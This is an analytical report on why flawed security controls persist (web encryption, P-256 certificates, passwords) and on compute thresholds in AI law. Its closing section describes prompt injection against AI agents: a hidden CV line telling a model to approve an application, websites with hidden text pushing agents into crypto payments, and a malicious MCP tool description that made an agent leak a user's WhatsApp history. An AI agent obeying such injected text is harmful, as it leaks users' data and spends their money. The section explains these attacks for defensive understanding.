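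By 2025 the largest remaining group of unencrypted pages was those at private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. Leaving these pages on HTTP is fairly reasonable, because an attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit them. Excluding private addresses raises the encrypted share from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows and from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux.

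Google's staff contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits to the remaining public sites and found that many could have switched without much difficulty, but nobody had paid attention to it. Some sites used HTTP only for an instant redirect to an encrypted page, which is too brief for a user to see a warning but long enough for an attacker to send the user somewhere else. If one page visit in 50 is unencrypted, an attacker has two such chances a day against a person who opens 100 pages.

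Since October 2026 Chrome has asked for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that the old "Not secure" label appeared only after Chrome had connected to the site, and that many users didn't notice it. Google could use the stronger warning because so few sites would trigger it. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. In the third quarter of 2026, HTTPS accounted for 95.1 per cent of requests to Cloudflare, including those from bots, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

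### Replacing the encryption itself

At the start of an HTTPS connection, the browser and the site agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone can read. A large enough quantum computer could work out the key from those messages. No such machine exists yet, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The usual remedy combines the old key exchange with a new one, ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both.

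Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key exchange for all the sites it serves in 2022, but it works only if the visitor's browser supports it. By 2025 it protected 52 per cent of human traffic to Cloudflare, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth to browser updates. By September 2026 it protected about 70 per cent of browser traffic, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026).

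That figure covers only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the customer's own server over a second connection, and only about 15 per cent of those servers supported the new method. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of servers. Still, one would expect this gap if a few companies can upgrade the first connection for everybody, while thousands of server owners have to upgrade the second.

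Certificates are now changing even faster. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. It and other US agencies also disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but did not name the methods at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred that a family of methods including P-256, which many authorities use to sign certificates, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject certificates from authorities with P-256 keys.

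The deadline is about fifteen weeks after the announcement, and roughly a quarter of current certificates depend on such keys. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, expects most site owners to notice nothing. Three certificate authorities issued nearly all the affected certificates and can issue the replacements with different keys. Most of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline anyway.

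American telephone companies also use P-256 to sign caller ID. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) explains that they can't change as quickly, because every carrier's equipment must first be able to check a second kind of signature.

A method that nobody has started using is even easier to drop. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion times less work. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No product depended on it, and engineers who needed such signatures already had ML-DSA. Cloudflare's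 *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* recommends ML-DSA as the best available for now.

### The power of a few companies

Browser makers, like the card networks with their liability rule, can impose a change on businesses that never agreed to it. That power has often protected users. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used one to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

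A browser maker can also use this power for its own benefit. Google runs the leading browser and search engine, as well as a very large advertising business. When it planned to block the cookies that rival advertisers use to follow people between sites, Britain's competition authority feared the change would favour Google's own advertising. In 2022 Google gave the authority legally binding commitments about how it would proceed, and later abandoned the plan.

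The P-256 decision doesn't look self-serving, since Google's own certificate authority issued about two thirds of the affected certificates. But Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256. Mozilla is also moving away from P-256 but has set no deadline, and says it has no inside information about the discoveries, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). A site owner who doubts the change is urgent can't examine the evidence, and will lose most Chrome visitors by refusing.

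Relying on a few organizations also creates new weak points. Let's Encrypt is now the largest certificate authority, so a long outage there would leave a large part of the web unable to renew its certificates. When Cloudflare encrypts a site for its owner, it normally decrypts the traffic on its own machines before passing it on, so it can read pages that an eavesdropper in a café no longer can.

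## What the historical cases share and where they differ

Unencrypted web pages dominated for about 22 years from 1995, longer than German companies took to give up forced password changes, although encryption spread fast once adoption began. The table below compares the seven histories. Telephone signalling and internet routing have separate rows because they turned out so differently, and "so far" marks a control that still dominates.

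| Control | Flaw public | Usable alternative | Lag in years | State in late 2026 | What released it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 1979 | 2022 (passkeys) | 47 so far | Still the usual way to log in | Nothing yet, though large platforms are changing the default |
| Forced password changes | 2010 | 2010 (dropping the rule) | 9 to 13 | NIST forbids them; the card industry still requires some | Standards bodies reversed their advice |
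| Telephone signalling (SS7) | 2008 | Only partial (filters) | 18 so far | In use wherever phones fall back on 2G or 3G | Nothing |
| Internet routing (BGP) | 1989 | 2011 (signed records) | 35, to half of address blocks signed | 70 per cent of blocks signed; most networks don't filter | Records that help before everyone has them, and large carriers that filter |
| Magnetic stripe, United States | About 1992 | About 1992 (chips) | More than 24 | Chips handle most shop payments; most cards keep a stripe | The 2015 liability shift |
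| Audits and checklists | Late 1990s | None agreed | None in the strict sense | Spreading, including to AI | Nothing, except for whole operating systems |
| Memory-unsafe languages | 1972 | 2015 for operating systems (Rust) | 54 so far | Most operating systems and browsers still depend on them | Partly released by safe languages for new code |
| Unencrypted web pages | 1995 | 1995 (HTTPS) | About 22 | About 5 per cent of traffic | Scandals, free certificates and browser makers |

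Three of the longest lags, those for passwords, memory-unsafe languages and unsigned routing, add up to 136 years. For 108 of those years, the people who would have had to switch had no suitable replacement. The lags are 4, 11 and 13 years if counted from when passkeys, Rust and signed routing records became available.

The length of a lag depends on when the alternative counts as usable. If HTTPS became usable only in December 2015, when free automatic certificates arrived, the web's lag was little more than a year. But requiring an alternative to suit everybody would make every lag disappear, because everybody would already be adopting it. A fairer test is whether people with similar needs were using the alternative at the time. French banks had chips by 1992 and online shops used HTTPS in the 1990s, so those dates seem right. Ordinary websites never widely adopted code-generating tokens,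 so the tokens don't count as a usable alternative for them, though they might for a bank.

Audits don't meet the definition of a known-inadequate control, because specialists who agree about their faults haven't agreed on a better way for a thousand customers to judge one supplier. Government evaluations of whole operating systems are the exception, and they continued for about 15 years after researchers began to show that they didn't help.

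### Scoring the six forces

A score of 2 means the force was a main one, 1 that it contributed, and 0 that it mattered little. The scores cover the years before anything led to a change in the control.

| Control | Network effects | Switching costs | Externalities | Veto players | Codification | Weak feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Forced password changes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
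| Telephone signalling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Internet routing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnetic stripe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audits and checklists | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory-unsafe languages | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unencrypted web pages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Several of these scores were close calls. Password expiry gets a 2 for codification and a 1 for veto players because many of the auditors, customers and chief executives who could each stop a company from dropping it were enforcing a written rule. The magnetic stripe gets a 0 for veto players because the card networks could impose a change on everyone, and eventually did. Unencrypted pages get a 2 for weak feedback because eavesdropping left no trace that a user could see. The score would be lower after Firesheep in 2010.

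Internet routing was the hardest case to score. Signing the whole path deserves a 2 for network effects, but signing only the origin of a route deserves a 1 at most, because it starts to help when far fewer networks have adopted it. The strength of network effects therefore depends on the proposed replacement as well as the old control, and engineers can sometimes reduce it by proposing something less ambitious.

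Externalities are the only force that appears in every row. The totals are less informative. The three controls that remain most firmly in place are telephone signalling, which scores 9, and passwords and audits, which score 8 each. This is weak support for the theory because anyone scoring the controls today knows how each case turned out. The totals also don't consistently track the lags. Memory-unsafe languages have one of the two lowest totals and the longest lag, while forced password changes score 7 and have the shortest completed lag.

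The list of forces may also be incomplete. Jedlička includes organisational routines among the usual causes of lock-in. Routine would help explain why password expiry persisted, since most employees who had to follow the rule believed in it.

### Why remedies don't transfer

Passwords and SS7 are mainly coordination problems, because a website that replaced passwords alone would lose visitors, and a telephone operator that replaced SS7 alone would lose connections. Forced password expiry and checklists are problems of rules and blame, because an organisation could drop either on its own but would have to justify the decision. The magnetic stripe on payment cards was a problem of who pays.

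Changing who pays for losses worked for payment cards, but it could make things worse for audits. If companies had to pay more for data breaches, and following a recognised framework gave them a defence in court, as it can in Ohio, they would want the certificate even more. Liability might persuade telephone operators to buy better filters against theft, because victims can see a theft on their bank statements. It would do little to protect a dissident from phone tracking, because people can't claim for harm they never learn about.

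Rewriting the rule worked for password expiry because an administrator can comply by changing a setting. If Congress had banned the magnetic stripe in 2005, Americans would have had cards that hardly any shop could read. A country that banned SS7 would cut its phones off from much of the world.

Lower costs helped web encryption spread, since a free certificate protects a connection as well as an expensive one. But much of an audit's value comes from the time somebody spends looking for faults. Delve sold fast audits, and an anonymous critic accused it of inventing the evidence.

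Four of the controls have lost their dominance by at least one measure: forced password expiry, unsigned routing, the magnetic stripe and unencrypted web pages. Gatekeepers helped in all four cases, whether standards bodies, large carriers, card networks or browser makers. But having a gatekeeper is not enough. The card networks had the power to shift liability long before they used it. The accountants' professional body writes the criteria for SOC 2 reports, and its members earn fees from producing them, so it has little reason to replace them.

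Disasters can also lead people to abandon an existing control or adopt a new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. The United States began requiring drug makers to seek approval before selling a medicine only after one called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the 1926 law that introduced some compulsory certification, because they thought aeroplanes couldn't succeed commercially without federal safety standards, but stricter rules came only after later crashes.

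Knowing about a flaw was never enough to remove a control that people already depended on, and neither was knowing about an alternative. The FIDO Alliance (2026) found in its consumer survey that 90 per cent of respondents had heard of passkeys, but only 49 per cent regularly used them where they could. People act on a flaw much faster when nobody would lose anything by dropping the control. HAWK, a signature method that no product used yet, lasted only a day after Anthropic published its attack on it.

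Research still mattered in the slower cases. Without the North Carolina study, the authorities would have had little more than an opinion against password expiry.

### Studies of other industries

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on disasters including Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. It also finds that knowledge isn't enough, since people had usually known about the danger beforehand. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it.

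Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from such cases. Organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, rush, and discourage bad news. They assume that safe parts make a safe system, and they push responsibility onto operators and users.

These lessons mostly concern what happens within organisations, whereas the forces that kept the stripe and SS7 in use act between them. A shop with an excellent safety culture still had little reason to buy a chip terminal in 2010. The six forces do not include haste, which Kroll and colleagues find in several disasters. Kroll and colleagues also warn that structures for managing AI risk are "forming and ossifying now". The disasters they study support the warning that safety work can become a ritual, but do not show how quickly a new practice becomes difficult to change.

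*Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines 11 cases of rule-breaking and draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. The cases include Three Mile Island, Lehman Brothers, Theranos and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and three were still under investigation. The study sorts the failures into three overlapping kinds. Institutional failures start with executives who don't commit to compliance. Procedural failures occur when training and procedures don't match an organisation's own policies. Performance failures occur when an employee or an automated system doesn't do what it should.

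Tkeshelashvili and Saade define compliance failure as being unable or unwilling to follow established safety procedures and legal requirements. That definition leaves out most of what went wrong in the seven histories. For example, a company that changed its passwords every 90 days was following the established procedure. The procedure itself was the problem, so better compliance would have meant following a bad procedure more closely.

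The two studies even disagree about whether safety procedures were violated at Chernobyl. Tkeshelashvili and Saade list such violations among the causes. Kroll and colleagues write that the operators insisted they had followed procedure and that investigators found no deviation from it. Yet the earlier study also quotes an international review that blamed a flawed shutdown system, "which had been known but not corrected", as were the inadequate controls in the seven histories.

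*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares seven American regimes through which government or industry makes companies protect sensitive data and sites, such as health records, payment cards, nuclear plants and chemical sites. It also draws on 17 interviews. It concludes that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, independent checks and real enforcement. For example, when the US Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security, a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as a second check at login.

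Mitch and colleagues therefore treat written standards as a remedy, while this report has so far described codification as something that preserves bad controls. Their evidence shows both effects. Some electricity companies ignored voluntary standards until a 2005 law made compliance enforceable. But the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites, and some covered companies said it was no longer relevant to them. The legal authority for that programme expired in 2023, so a written rule can also lapse entirely, including the parts that work. RAND's study doesn't establish which regimes produce the best security, because too little data is public. Its four elements are better supported as a guide to getting companies to comply than as a guide to improving security.

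*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) puts more emphasis on the risk of acting too late. It finds from other industries that agreeing on a standard early takes far less effort than making incompatible systems work together once they are entrenched. This is a good argument for an early standard where systems have to connect, but a weaker one for early adoption of a safety test that nobody has yet shown to work.

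*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on workshops about standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. Experts presented each history to an invited group, so the report is more a summary of informed opinion than a test. It cites government auditors, who found that the US workplace safety agency took over seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. If amending a standard takes about as long, a bad one can last for years even when nobody defends it.

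Medical devices show that age alone is poor evidence against a safety control. A manufacturer can get quicker approval in the United States by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After many small changes, the latest device may differ greatly from the one originally tested, a problem known as predicate creep. One proposed fix was to bar comparisons with devices more than ten years old. But Narayanan and colleagues report that the oldest devices, which never went through the modern approval process, tend to be simpler, safer and better understood, and regulators recall them less often. Predicate creep is also almost the reverse of lock-in, because the product changes while the approval stays the same.

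### What these cases can't show

The choice of cases shaped the conclusions of all these studies. Disasters and scandals draw attention to broken rules and bad management, and regulatory regimes draw attention to regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that researchers who borrow from safety regulation in other fields likewise tend to recommend the oversight models in their own case studies.

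Most of the seven histories are well known because the control lasted, so they make persistence look normal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the foundations of the internet to show that early technical decisions can persist despite emerging risks. But serving web pages unencrypted was also an early decision, and that practice has nearly disappeared.

Choosing cases from controls in use today overrepresents long-lived ones, even if nobody is looking for good stories. Suppose that each year specialists publish flaws in ten controls, and that users replace nine of them after two years and the tenth after 40. In a typical year, 18 short-lived controls and 40 long-lived ones would be in use. The long-lived controls would make up 69 per cent of the flawed controls in use, although they are only 10 per cent of all flawed controls.

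We therefore can't estimate from these histories how likely a new control is to persist after it is known to be inadequate. We also can't conclude that the six forces caused the delays, because that would require cases where the same forces were strong but the control disappeared quickly anyway.

A fair sample would select cases by their flaws, regardless of outcome. Researchers could take every security protocol for which specialists published a failure between, say, 1995 and 2005, and follow each one to its replacement or to the present. They would define dominance and a usable alternative in advance. People who didn't know the outcomes would score the forces, using only documents from the time. A control still in use would count only for the years observed so far.

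The sample would also have to be much larger. If 30 per cent of flawed controls last more than ten years, an estimate of that share from a random sample of eight would have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. With 100 controls, the margin would be about 9 points.

### Six questions for a new convention

The forces are still useful as a list of things to check while a convention is young and changing it is cheap. Each becomes a question:

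- What would the first organisation to abandon the convention lose if all the others kept it?
- Which products, skills and records will depend on it in five years, and what would it cost to replace them?
- Who suffers if it fails, and do those people have any say in whether to keep it?
- Whose agreement would a change need, and could anybody impose one on the rest?
- Which laws, contracts or audits will require it by name, and how long would it take to amend them?
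- What result, by what date, would persuade its supporters that it doesn't work?

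## Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models need extra oversight. The European Union sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and Illinois set it at 10²⁶. The older threshold dates from October 2023, so the practice is recent enough for the six questions to be useful.

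### Counting the operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a common rule of thumb: training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

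Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, falls below the EU's threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

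*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips take around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips would take a week to reach 10²⁵ and ten weeks to reach 10²⁶. Real training runs take longer because they use chips less efficiently.

Lawmakers like this measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the EU AI Act's reasoning that training takes so much planning that developers should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. The threshold also spares small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice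 a year.

Developers count their own computing use, though. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime has an independent technical way to check whether the reported figure is accurate or the company has disclosed every relevant run.

### A stopgap that outlived its order

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. No publicly known model had reached that level. The order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting, and the 10²⁶ threshold applied only until then. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final definition.

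California's legislature also used the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, along with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses 10²⁶ again. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety, so a badly placed threshold does less damage, and his two decisions are less inconsistent than they look.

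New York's RAISE Act originally had both the 10²⁶-operation threshold and a $100 million cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Another clause addressed one known weakness of compute thresholds by covering some cheaper models trained on a larger model's output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. They removed the cost test and adopted California's definition, which has no clause covering models trained on a larger model's output.

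Both states' laws repeat the revoked order's phrase about integer or floating-point operations, but neither includes the order's lower threshold for biological models. The main threshold, which the order introduced, has outlasted it, much as the 90-day figure remained in password policies copied from old guidelines.

| Measure | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
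| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Enacted in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Bill before the House of Representatives |

Under the California and New York laws, a developer that has started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has heavier duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither law applies to a company that has never started training such a model, whatever its revenue.

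### Washington and the states

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. One attempt, a ten-year ban on such laws in a budget bill, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

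In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for the most advanced models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois, including the 10²⁶ threshold. In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its override of state law has no time limit, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three states' laws as its targets.

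Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In November three House members outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would let states go further than the federal rules. Congress had passed none of these by early December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Anything the next Congress passes could be vetoed by a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

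### What the count misses

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate holds for three years, a level of performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU's threshold.

A second weakness is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this requires 8.1 × 10²³ operations. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 4.8 × 10²². The total is under a tenth of the EU's threshold, although training the large model took about 44 times as much. The small model will usually be less capable than the large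 one, but more capable than one would expect from the compute used to train it.

Developers can also use more computing power while a model answers, by having it reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does this. None of the regimes it reviews attaches any duty to this later computing. Users pay for it with every question, which limits large-scale misuse, but someone who needs only one good answer can afford to spend a lot on it.

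DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the computing power set by the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that set by California's, yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts it among the models near the state of the art in August 2025. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, took slightly less, about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations (it uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens). Anyone can download either model and remove its safeguards. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations does cover many of the leading models, however. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that several flagship systems had crossed it by February 2025.

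### A bad measure of risk or a good first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She concluded that thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and likely to fail. If governments used them anyway, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the technology changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

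Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and said it should never be the only basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. They wanted it only as a first filter, to pick out models that regulators should hear about and developers should test. They argued that no other measure was as good for that purpose, because compute tracks a model's ability fairly well and developers can calculate it early and cheaply.

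The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both want the threshold to change over time and other measures to supplement it. But the argument for using the threshold as a first filter deals better with harmless models above it than with dangerous models below it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some extra paperwork and testing, and in the EU it can contest the classification by showing that the model's abilities do not pose a systemic risk. A dangerous model below the threshold isn't sent for testing at all, so there needs to be another way to find such models.

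In the EU, *Article 51* lets the European Commission designate a model of any size if its abilities or impact match those of models above the computing-power threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and how many people use the model. California and New York have no equivalent, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to their laws.

It is harder to say what should replace compute. A model's abilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but measuring them requires a finished model and agreed tests. Revenue and spending are easy to check, but they describe a company instead of a model, and a small company can release a dangerous model. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects any fixed number to become obsolete but prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. Specialists have published and largely accepted the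 flaws in compute thresholds but haven't agreed on anything better, so these thresholds meet at most the first of the three tests for a known-inadequate control.

### Who can move the line

Two trends make any fixed compute threshold go out of date. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months. More and more models therefore cross the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable, which is a reason to raise it. But training is also becoming more efficient, so smaller training runs can produce dangerous abilities, and that is a reason to lower it. Officials therefore need to be able to adjust the threshold in either direction.

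The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its computing-power threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's member governments object within a few months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a model for quick revision. But the threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, more than two years after the Act became law and about 20 months after DeepSeek-V3 appeared. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. In early 2025, LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced, and designating a model takes more staff time than checking its reported computing power against the threshold.

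California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting on 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment and the governor sign it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 states that smaller systems may pose risks and recommends that future safety legislation consider more than computing power. In New York, the Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, but the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute. So far New York is the only one of these jurisdictions to have revised its test. Before the law took effect, the state dropped the accompanying cost test but kept the 10²⁶ figure.

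The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a Commerce Department official review the computing-power threshold at least every two years and would let that official "by regulation increase" it, but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold.

One argument for this design is that abilities that seemed dangerous in one year's best model may turn out to be manageable by the time small models have them, in which case the threshold should rise with the largest models. The bill's supporters also want to cover only a handful of companies. But if they are wrong about the danger from smaller models, Congress would have to pass another law to correct the mistake. In the meantime, the bill would bar states from adding their own rules on the same subjects.

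### Is the number freezing?

The strongest reason compute thresholds persist is that they are written into law. Four laws contain one, and American legislators copied theirs from a temporary rule. Each copy makes the next more likely, because legislators who pick a different number can be accused of creating a patchwork of rules for companies. New York has already dropped its clause on distillation under that pressure.

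How many people or institutions can block a change to the threshold depends on the law. In Europe, the Commission can change it unless either of two other institutions objects. In California, a change needs approval from both houses of the legislature and the governor. If the FRONTIER Act passes, one official will be able to raise the US federal threshold, but lowering it will require approval from the House, the Senate and probably the president.

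These thresholds are cheap to change, which is the best reason to expect that they won't last as long as the magnetic stripe. Nobody has to buy equipment or retrain staff when a threshold changes, and developers already know roughly how much compute they use. Lowering a threshold would require reports from developers that didn't have to write them before, and the biggest companies among them would also have to publish a safety framework. Those developers would object, but complying would cost little compared with training a model.

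Compute rules can also disappear quickly. The first one lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it, and a single federal law could override three more. The number 10²⁶ has lasted longer than any rule containing it. California's first annual review will show whether an official recommendation can change the number.

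## AI agents that cannot tell instructions from data

The main security weakness of AI agents comes from the way language models process text, so it is harder to fix than a compute threshold, which legislators can change by rewriting one number. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so it can send emails, run programs or make payments as well as answer questions.

Agents often have to process text from strangers, such as web pages and incoming emails. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates commands from material to work on, so a sentence in a web page can act as a command. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's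 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may do so.

Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in September 2022. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It is now rare because programmers can send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate channel for data. David C therefore thinks that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection, and he advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security,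 still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Criminals have begun to use prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Another security company, Check Point, detected about five times as many injection attempts in May 2026 as in March, according to *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Both companies sell protection, and detections can rise because a company looks harder. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

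### A shared connection to tools

Before late 2024, developers usually had to write a separate connection for each pair of AI application and outside service. Connecting ten applications to a hundred services could take 1,000 connections. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules that any application and any service can follow. With MCP, the same job takes 110 pieces of software, one for each application and each service.

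A service connects to an AI application by running an MCP server, which gives the application a list of tools described in ordinary language. The model uses the descriptions to pick a tool, the application sends the request, and the server returns a result for the model to read. The descriptions and results both come from outside, so either can carry an injected command. In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a malicious server that posed as a source of random facts and later changed its tool description. According to SmarterArticles, the new description misled the agent into sending a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved.

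MCP's first version had no rules for checking who was using a server. Developers mostly ran servers on their own computers, so this mattered little. In March 2025 the maintainers added OAuth, a common standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. They tightened the rules twice more that year and again in July 2026, but the protocol still doesn't require servers to check users' identities.

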